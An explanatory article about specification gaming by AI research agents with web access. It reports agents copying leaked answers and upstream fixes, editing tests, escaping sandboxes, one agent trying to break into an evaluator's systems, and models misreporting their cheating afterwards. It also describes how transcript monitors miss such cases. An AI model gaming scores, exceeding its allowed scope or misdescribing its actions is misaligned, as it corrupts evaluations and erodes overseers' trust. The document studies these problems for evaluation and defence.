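# Specification gaming and unintended tool use by research agents with live web access

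## What research agents can reach and what counts as gaming a task

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. Researchers have seen it for years in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and they now see it in research agents too. A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search, page fetching and code execution to research a question or solve an open-ended technical task. Many of these agents have live web access, which means they can use the live internet rather than a stored copy. An agent with this access can sometimes look up the answer to a test problem and score the same as if it had worked the problem out.

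Developers and prospective users rely on such scores to decide what a model is good for, so a score that mixes skill with looking things up can mislead them. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### From request to answer

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and tools, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

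*OpenSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for six monthly labour-market measures for Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi, from January through June 2024. On a conventional harness, the model would begin by writing a search request. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), for instance, that request names the search tool and gives one or more query strings. The harness passes them to a commercial search service, which returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The model picks some addresses and calls a page-fetch tool, which reads the first part of a page and returns a summary of whatever is relevant to the query. Once it has found the figures, the model can write a short program to extract them and arrange them by state and month. The harness runs the program and returns the output or an error. After each result, the model either continues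 or writes its answer.

Liu and colleagues recorded OpenAI's Codex, which worked in bigger steps because it also put searching and fetching inside programs. One program ran a batch of searches for the statistical series. The agent looked over the sources, then wrote code that downloaded data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and from FRED, a Federal Reserve database, and parsed the monthly records. The run ended with a 24-row table.

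A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The transcript is the record of that run, including messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. In an evaluation, a scorer (also called a grader) marks the result, and it is often a program.

### A code tool is also a web browser

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues switched off Codex's built-in web search whenever the agent was using their Python library. The agent still searched the web, as they intended, because a program with a network connection can send the same requests as a browser. Some evaluators overlook this when they remove a search tool. The relevant measure is tool reach, meaning everything an agent can read or change through its tools, whether or not the designers intended it, and the list of tools is a poor guide to it.

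Some harnesses rely on overlap between tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the page-fetch tool's description directs the agent to the command line if it needs the raw contents of an image or archive. In other cases the overlap is accidental. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that setting web search to "disabled" in Codex removed the native search tool but left another one available through a set of connected apps. The researchers found attempts to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs, discarded every block of runs in which one occurred, and turned the apps off. The gap in the network restriction was present in every run made under that configuration, and the researchers had to audit the logs to learn which agents had tried to use it.

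Evaluators usually run an agent's commands, but not the model itself, in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what those commands can access. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the evaluation software stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI grades isolation separately for tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code), for the host (whether it can break out onto the machine underneath) and for the network (which outside systems it can contact). Removing a search tool restricts the tooling but not the network. To restrict the network, evaluators can cut it off entirely, use an allowlist of the only sites an agent may reach, or use a blocklist of sites it may not.

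Agents with broad web access do not necessarily misuse it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) gave coding agents web access through both dedicated tools and the command line. A manual check found no cheating, and web access made up less than 1% of the tool calls.

### What designers want, what they write, what the scorer checks

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers and good marks without learning the material. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) turns this into a two-part test for language models. An action counts if the model's developers or users did not intend it and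 the evaluation function still scores it highly. Many people call this "reward hacking", though some keep that phrase for exploits that a model learns during training.

Both definitions depend on what the designers intended, which is seldom the same as what they wrote down. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in), and the revealed specification (what the system does). For research agents, it helps to split the design specification into the written instructions the agent gets and the check the scorer applies, because the two can differ.

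SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software, has all of these layers. Its designers want to know whether an agent can fix bugs. According to Epoch AI, they give the agent the code as it stood before the fix and the text of the bug report. The scorer then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Passing both sets is evidence of a good fix but doesn't guarantee one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had open-source maintainers review agents' patches for this benchmark, and the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests. Such a patch isn't necessarily gaming, because it may be a clumsy attempt at the real fix.

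An experiment at Microsoft had the widest gap between what agents were told to do and what the tests checked. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, told agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a library of reusable parts. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour by driving a demo page, and in twelve of the runs the agents could run the suite and see which tests passed. In seven of those twelve, the agents wrote some or all of the behaviour directly into the demo, left the matching parts of the library unused or missing, and still passed 221 or 222 tests. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that does nothing. One agent's demo still passed all 29 resizing tests, while 12 of the 29 failed in a run where the demo depended on the library. The researchers decline to call this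 cheating or reward hacking because, they say, the tests were sound and no answer had leaked. It still fits the definition of specification gaming, because the instructions asked for a library and the agents scored highly without one.

Unintended solutions can also be welcome. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a Lego brick's bottom face and turned the brick over instead of stacking it. They put this on the same spectrum as Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win the game, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Anthropic reports a case between these two, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

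### Solution contamination, grader gaming and cheating

Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, December 2025) define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, solving the task in a way that undermines the measurement. They classify cases by what the model exploits.

In solution contamination, the agent solves the task with information that the designers did not mean it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the test imitates. CAISI found examples in capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the competitor breaks into a system or analyzes a file to find a hidden string, the flag, and submits it as proof. Many of these tasks come from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. An agent that finds a published solution can submit the flag without breaking into anything.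 Contamination can also happen without the web. CAISI discovered that it had left one flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

Search-time contamination occurs when a web search during a test returns material from the test itself. CAISI's *Background* cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark questions on a site that hosted the answers. Liu and colleagues began with 200 tasks from each of two web-research benchmarks and had to drop 31 from one and 33 from the other because the transcripts showed that answer material had reached the agent. Search-time contamination differs from training-data contamination, where the answers were already in the text a model learned from, and it can affect even tests written after the model's training ended.

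In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task, which doesn't require a leaked answer. On one benchmark in CAISI's logs, agents were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to produce a specific effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Some overwhelmed the server with traffic instead, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only the effect.

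AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules explicitly disallow, in order to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. This definition depends on whether the action was allowed, whereas CAISI's focuses on the damage to the measurement. An agent that takes such an action but still fails the task has cheated by AISI's definition, but it would not appear in CAISI's headline figures, which cover only attempts that produced a passing score.

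### Three questions about an old bug

CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the other software packages a project depends on. An agent given a bug report from several years ago could use that access to download the project's current release, in which the maintainers had already fixed the bug, find the corrected function and copy the change. The tests would pass because the maintainers wrote them to accompany that fix. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 model doing this, and Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes much newer models often doing the same.

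By CAISI's reasoning, the route was unintended because a programmer facing a new bug cannot look ahead to how somebody else solved it, so a score earned that way is weak evidence of how the agent would do at work. But whether a route is unintended depends on the purpose of the test. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to show how well an agent uses everything around a codebase, so broad access is part of the task, and that access becomes a problem when it changes what the score means. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a borderline case, in which an agent at the AI company Poolside was working on a graphics problem and found a similar, already solved one on a programmer's website. The agent drew on the code but could not copy the answer outright. Engineers do this every day, and Adams and colleagues would not dismiss it as cheating.

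Whether an agent broke a rule depends on how the instructions are worded. If they say only that the agent may go online to install packages, an agent that reads a package it has installed can violate the intent of the test without breaking a written rule. CAISI bases its cheating label on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a rule. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its instructions for one set of capture-the-flag tasks never told agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs. An agent could therefore game those tasks while obeying every rule. CAISI also reports that another benchmark's rules banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although the evaluators thought it quite reasonable to download the source code. An agent could break that rule by doing legitimate work.

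Downloading a public package does not affect anyone outside the test in any way that matters. AISI reports a run that did reach outside the test, on an impossible task, meaning one that nobody can solve by the intended route because of a mistake in its design or set-up. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It set off a security alert but did no damage. Unlike the old-bug agent, which spoiled a measurement, this agent involved a service that had no part in the test and targeted the evaluator's own systems.

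All three questions are needed because the answer to one doesn't determine the others. An agent can make its score invalid while following every instruction, and an agent that breaks an instruction may not score any higher for it.

### Why the label leaves intent open

AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent, and CAISI does not try to establish whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome. This does not matter for CAISI's purpose, because the score is equally wrong either way.

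The evidence on intent is also poor. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models often described their actions as allowed, which may in some cases have been a real misunderstanding. Often the chain of thought contained no reasoning about the action. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it, so the neutral label does not mean the behavior was innocent. Even a stated reason can leave intent unclear. In one o3 transcript that CAISI published, the model wrote, before fetching the later code from the web, that it was doing so for "a lesson". This could be a pretext or a plain description of how programmers learn, and the transcript is not enough to tell which.

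## Why wider reach makes unintended solutions more likely: the theory

The relationship between a score and the actions an agent can take gives us reason to expect shortcuts, whatever the agent intends by them.

### A larger set of actions

Let A be the set of all courses of action available to an agent in a run. Each has an expected score R and an intended value U, which is what the result is worth to the designers. An agent that optimises the score perfectly picks the course of action with the highest R. Connecting the agent to the web adds courses of action to A and removes none, so the highest attainable R cannot fall. But the agent does not choose by U, so U falls whenever the new top-scoring course of action is worth less to the designers than the old one.

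Suppose an agent passes a task 20% of the time by the intended route, and the web holds a published answer that the agent can find and copy correctly 60% of the time. Suppose also that an honest solution is worth 1 and a copied one is worth 0. Without web access, the best R is 0.2, and U is also 0.2. With web access, copying raises R to 0.6 but lowers U to 0.

An agent that can tell when its honest attempt has failed does even better if it copies only after a failure. If the two routes fail independently, it passes 68% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) and U stays at 0.2. The designers lose no honest solutions, but they measure a 68% pass rate for an agent that would pass only 20% of the time through honest attempts alone. An agent that is short of time or tokens has a reason to skip the honest attempt.

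Wider reach can also raise U, for instance by letting the agent read a manual. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh an agent's reach, accuracy and values in deciding whether to delegate a decision to it. In one of their examples, a person can open any of three boxes with uncertain payoffs, and an agent with the same beliefs and values can open those and two more that always pay. Delegating is clearly worthwhile, even if the agent charges a modest fee. They add that wider reach can make things much worse if the extra options are bad. A web connection supplies both manuals and answer keys, so the argument cannot establish whether U rises or falls without information about what is available online and whether the scorer can tell the difference.

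*Proof-of-Use* (2025) applies the point to research agents, whose search engines and browsers expand their set of actions and let them influence the sources from which their reward is later computed. In an older experiment that varied the action set directly, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents to drive cars in a traffic simulator and let some adjust their acceleration in finer steps than others. Finer control left the score roughly unchanged but worsened the outcome the designers cared about. However, this result comes from one simulator, and finer control of acceleration is very different from access to a browser.

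### Two calculations

The first concerns exposure. If each page an agent reads has the same small probability q of containing the answer, independently of the others, the chance of meeting the answer at least once in n pages is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.001 this comes to about 5% at 50 pages and 63% at 1,000.

Both assumptions are wrong. Agents search with the task's own wording, which should lead them to leaks more often than random browsing would. Leaks also cluster, because some tasks have published answers and others have none. Suppose one task in ten has a leak, and q is 0.01 for those tasks. The average page still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an answer, but exposure across all tasks is about 4% at 50 pages and levels off at 10%, however many pages the agents read. An agent that finds an answer also may not use it.

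The second calculation concerns difficulty. An agent succeeds honestly with probability s, and when it fails, a shortcut rescues a share c of the failures. The share of its passes that are really shortcuts is then

(1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c)

With c fixed at 0.05, the results are:

| Honest success (s) | Runs passed by shortcut | All runs passed | Share of passes that are shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
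| 20% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The shortcut hardly becomes more common down the table, but it makes up a larger share of the passes because honest passes become rare. This is a problem for anyone who writes very hard tests to stay ahead of the models. An agent that can really solve 1% of the tasks scores 6%, which looks like a sixfold improvement.

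If a task is impossible to complete in the normal way, s is zero, so every pass is a shortcut and the pass rate measures c directly. Researchers can design such tasks on purpose, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did in three of their eight settings. Tasks can also be impossible by accident, as some were in the ExploitGym runs behind the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

Treating c as constant is the weak point. A very hard problem may have no published answer to find, which would lower c, or it may keep the agent searching for longer, which would raise it.

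### When can anyone rule gaming out?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can safely optimise a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy and lower the expected true reward.

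They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no change in its behavior that earns more reward leaves the owner worse off. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because it then earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

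The definition requires only one bad pair within the set, so adding policies can create such a pair but never remove one. This repeats the action-set argument without assuming that the agent finds the best-scoring action.

Their main theorem is bleaker. A policy's expected reward is calculated by multiplying how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted, by the reward for doing so, then adding the results. Each policy can therefore be drawn as a point in space, and each reward function as a direction in which value increases. If the policies fill any solid region, however small, reward functions with different directions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On such a set, a proxy that is safe in this sense must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal, unless the true reward itself gives them all the same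 value. Considering only high-scoring policies doesn't help, because those fill a region too.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful safe proxy always exists for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the points must not all lie on one line. But the result does not guarantee that the proxy a designer has already written is safe.

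The standard is extremely strict, since one reversed pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no training process would ever lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability leaves open whether the resulting behaviour does good or harm.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference. In the toy example, with honest work as the reference, the proxy is hackable if outright copying is the best-scoring policy available. If the agent can work honestly first and copy after failing, that policy scores best and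 its true value matches the reference. The proxy is then not hackable under this definition, even though the agent scores 68% with a skill of 20%. The definition is meant to protect outcomes, so it can miss damage to the measurement that an evaluation is meant to provide.

### Many tools, few checks

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyze agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether one tool's output suited the other. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 qualities and 20 tools give 210. An evaluator who makes two checks per tool covers 10 of the 15, but only 40 of the 210. Unless evaluation effort grows with the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls toward zero as tools are added.

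Their conclusion that gaming gets worse without bound as tools multiply does not follow from their own equations. In the model, the agent gives each unchecked quality the designer's own weight times (1 − λ), where λ is how far the score drives its behaviour, and gives checked qualities extra weight on top of that. If nobody checks anything, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the agent divides its effort exactly as the designer would wish. Lower coverage therefore need not mean worse distortion, which also depends on how heavily the few checked qualities count. The counting result still holds, but the number of tools is a poor measure of a research agent's reach, because a single code tool with a network connection can contact most of the internet.

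### How training makes a shortcut frequent

Reinforcement learning explains much of why an agent would be a strong optimiser of scores. In one widely used method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a model makes several attempts at the same problem and a scorer marks each one. The update then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the toy agent begins this training by copying in 10 of every 100 attempts. The 90 honest attempts yield 18 passes and the 10 copied ones yield 6, for an average pass rate of 24%. Copying passes 60% of the time, well above that average, and honest work passes 20% of the time, below it, so the update shifts the model toward copying. The next batch contains more copying, and the process repeats. This requires only occasional copying at the start, not any prior intent to cheat. *Reinforcement Learning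 with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO settles at a higher probability of reward than the starting model had, however the passes are obtained.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this in two small models, of three and four billion parameters, that were being trained on programming problems and could alter the check that scored them. The models tried tampering from the start and mostly failed. After about ten training steps they switched to solving the problems honestly, but the problems were hard and they rarely passed. From about step 25 they went back to tampering and succeeded. On easier problems one model stayed honest throughout, while the other, which solved fewer of them, returned to tampering. When Wu and Tang capped the number of honest successes that could count toward each update, both models returned to tampering sooner.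 The difficulty calculation therefore applies during training too, because shortcuts supply a larger share of the reward when honest passes are scarcer. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models alter the check, so their result supports the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it operates elsewhere.

There is also evidence from larger models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the rate of specification gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest. Part of the rise may be due to greater competence, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them.

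### Where the argument stops

No real agent searches every possible action for the highest score, and weaker optimisation can be harmless or useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable optimiser of an imperfect proxy does worse than an uninformed policy, unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. It also proves that, with far less information, there is some proxy for which weaker optimisation beats that policy. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies, of which five lowered the true reward and four did not.

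The argument's larger gap is that it doesn't cover a model that has learned to respect the scope of its task. Such a model picks the best-scoring action among those it considers permitted, so adding an action it considers forbidden doesn't change its choice. In the difficulty formula, c depends on whether a shortcut exists, whether the agent finds it, and whether the agent takes it. Reach affects the first two. The third depends on the model, and may explain why a manual check of the web-connected coding agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* found no cheating. The exposure formula still applies to a scrupulous agent, because a leaked answer can turn up in its search results.

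### Predictions

The theory makes predictions that transcripts and controlled tests can check.

- Effort: agents that read more pages should meet leaked answers more often, with the curve flattening where only some tasks have leaks. Longer reasoning over the same pages is harder to call, because a model might use the time to find a loophole or to think better of one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low in all six models they compared, but the error bars overlapped in three, and both Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all.
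- Difficulty: the share of passes that are shortcuts should climb steeply as tasks get harder and reach 100% on impossible ones. The share of all runs should rise only slightly if c holds steady, so an audit needs to report both figures.
- Reach: blocking the web should lower scores most on tasks with published answers. A drop alone proves little, because an honest agent loses its manuals too. Comparing old tasks with new, unpublished ones would separate the two effects. Wang and Huang predict in addition that giving the same model more tools will worsen the qualities nobody checks.
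- Capability: the theory gives no fixed direction here, which makes AISI's comparison of cheating rates with capability especially informative. A better model solves more tasks honestly and is also better at finding shortcuts. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while c stays at 0.05, the shortcut share of passes falls from 17% to 5%. If c rises to 0.3 as well, the share goes up to 23%. The change may also be abrupt. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, smaller models eased a car onto a busy highway, while larger ones learned to keep it parked on the ramp, which raised the average speed of traffic and left the passengers stuck.

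## Audits of evaluation transcripts

Evaluators can check several of these predictions against existing records, because harnesses usually save a transcript of every run. In an audit, people or models search the transcripts for runs in which the agent took an unintended route. Auditors can't identify these runs from the score, because a copied flag earns the same credit as one found by breaking into a server.

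Auditing transcripts takes a lot of reading. AISI once reviewed 6,390 transcripts of capture-the-flag attempts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Its researchers read a sample closely, searched for key phrases, and had a language model label the messages in some of the runs. They found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was a poor measure of its skill. Audits can also raise scores by uncovering flawed tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark. Without those tasks, the share of tasks that a model could pass five times out of five, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

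### Reviewer models and their rubrics

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that sends each transcript to three language models, along with the score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the shortcuts CAISI already knew about on the benchmark, gives examples of what to flag and what not to flag, and includes an "other" category for anything new. Each model returns the categories that apply, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the messages it relied on. The tool combines the three verdicts, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

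CAISI got far fewer false alarms once it gave reviewers the benchmark's own write-ups of the intended solutions. Designers of capture-the-flag tasks hide flags in odd places, so a legitimate solution can look suspicious to a reviewer that hasn't been told where the flag was supposed to be. The reviewers also had trouble working out from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the result too.

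CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, for example every internet search. People then read the flagged runs and tightened the rubric. Where the three reviewers disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule. Starting with too many flags makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but will probably never see a case the reviewers missed.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to a joint guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, which collects lessons on transcript analysis from several organisations. In it, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewer models sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or report something that isn't in the transcript. They recommend making the reviewer cite the relevant passage, having people label a validation set, ideally without seeing the reviewer's verdicts,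 and repeating the validation whenever the reviewer model changes. Their example scanner, which detects refusals, reached 99.0% accuracy over four labels on 400 samples. Refusals are easy to detect, but deciding whether an agent opened a web page to read documentation or to look for the answer requires much more context.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more adversarial process built by Scale AI. A program first flags events such as contact with outside hosts in each passing transcript. A judge model then decides whether the pass was legitimate. If it accepts the pass, a second judge looks for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If it objects, the second judge checks whether the cited evidence supports the objection. Another model settles disagreements, which changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

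Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs to check this process. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34, but their chance-corrected agreement score of 0.25 implies that they would have agreed on about 32 by chance, because most runs received the same label. They agreed on the finer three-way label in 31 runs, and the judges matched them on all 31. This comparison excludes the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones.

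### Why the counts are lower bounds

Suppose 5 of 2,500 runs contain a real shortcut, and the reviewers catch 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of the other runs. They will flag 4 real cases and about 25 false ones. People who read those 29 transcripts can discard the false ones, but they won't find the fifth shortcut because its transcript wasn't flagged. After people have checked every flag, nearly all the remaining errors are missed shortcuts.

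Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to read a sample of unflagged transcripts too, to estimate how much the reviewers missed. The sample must be large when the behaviour is rare. An auditor who reads n unflagged transcripts and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of missed cases is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one missed case per thousand runs would take about 3,000 clean transcripts, more than the whole audit in the example. The guide also suggests a less laborious option: flag something broad, such as any internet use, and have people read every flagged transcript.

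AISI estimated how often its monitor missed cheating by running it on examples that people had already found. This test can only measure misses among the kinds of cheating people can recognise, so it excludes shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Reviewer models also have limits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate reward hacks, and finds that current agents do not do this well enough.

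Whether the reported rates are lower bounds depends on how false positives were checked. CAISI had people validate each successful case it reported. AISI's rates come from an automated monitor that it revised several times to reduce false positives, so they are lower bounds only if the remaining false positives are fewer than the cases the monitor missed.

### CAISI's audit of older models

In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman published CAISI's findings from its stored transcripts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors surpassed them long ago, so the results are now mainly useful as history and as an example of how to read such counts.

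| Benchmark | Unintended route | Successful cases | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 capture-the-flag tasks | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Removed a check or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks in CAISI's internal version | Produced the required effect without using the specified flaw | At least five models | 4.8% |

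The percentages pool all the models together, which hides differences between them. CAISI ran five models once each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 2,490 runs. Both code-lookup cases came from o3 and make up 0.4% of its runs, while the five o4-mini cases make up 1.0% of that model's runs. The percentages are also shares of all runs, but readers need the share of passes, which is larger, to judge how much a score is inflated.

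CAISI notes that GPT-5 found flags online more often than its predecessor, o3. This is very weak evidence of a trend, because GPT-5 did so three times and o3 once, and the number of attempts differed between the models.

CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw, has by far the highest rate, at 4.8%. The cases cluster on particular tasks, several of which more than one model solved in an unintended way. The rate therefore largely reflects how many of the benchmark's tasks allowed unintended solutions. Its developers have since released a version that closes loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt it.

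Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, agents changed the tests that would judge their code. o4-mini did this most often, in eight cases. The changes had no effect on scores because the scorer restores the original tests before marking. Claude Opus 4 looked at project history entries made after the bug report, but CAISI found no case in which it read the fix.

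The low success rates are therefore partly due to the benchmark's defences, and attempts are a better guide to what the models were inclined to do. Attempts are harder to interpret, however, since a human competitor might also guess at a flag after running out of ideas. Some agents edited the local copy of a target's source code that CAISI had given them for testing, and CAISI only presumes that they were trying to weaken the real target.

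CAISI has since taken its coding evaluations offline, so a later audit of them would find fewer lookups even if the models had not changed.

### Five newer models at AISI

AISI's July 2026 study tested five models on capture-the-flag tasks, each with a stated scope and set of rules. It counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. None of the prompts encouraged cheating, but every model tried it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

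| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If each model had about 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus three percentage points, or more if attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. The rates for the three OpenAI models are then too close to rank. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance.

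AISI sees no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability. This fits the theory, which predicted no fixed direction. AISI also concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, have a large influence. That is a reasonable guess, but five models from two developers can't establish it, because the models differ in both training and capability. A weaker model may also spend longer stuck on a task and so have more chances to try something else.

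The common shortcuts were searching the internet for solutions, attacking or gaining extra privileges on systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some runs contained more than one. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions more than any other model, according to The Decoder, while the Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. A single cheating rate combines these behaviors, although a web search and an attack on the machine hosting the test have very different consequences.

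In the most serious case, a model given an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its infrastructure had been less secure. The case illustrates how far an agent may go when honest work cannot succeed, but a single run is not enough to estimate how often a model would do the same.

AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, has not reported any score that a model obtained by cheating. The rates above therefore do not measure how inflated its published scores are.

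### Asking the model, and reading its reasoning

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An auditor who relied on confessions would miss many cases, and more for some models than for others, which would distort both the total count and comparisons between models.

The chain of thought did little better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning before the cheating step in 87% of its cheating cases. That model decides at each step how much reasoning to write out, if any. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

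The two percentages measure different gaps. For Opus 4.7, an auditor mostly has no reasoning to read, while for GPT-5.6 Sol there may be a page of reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut. Neither gap is evidence that the model was hiding something. In both cases, auditors have to rely mainly on the tool calls, which record what the agent did.

Audits that apply a strict test of intent will tend to undercount violations by models that write down less of their reasoning. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if the evidence shows a concrete exploit, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and some bearing on the grade. Sometimes the agent's actions are enough to meet this standard. In one run, the agent fetched the original project's version of the test file it was supposed to write, asked for the text "verbatim", and produced a file with the same structure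 and expected values. If the request had been less revealing and the agent had written no reasoning, the same conduct could have fallen short of the standard.

### When most of the passes are shortcuts

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and found that shortcuts affect scores more than CAISI's rates might suggest. The largest numbers come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks from real projects. They compared each developer's models on tasks that all of those models had passed, but used smaller sets for the two newest models, which passed fewer tasks.

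| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
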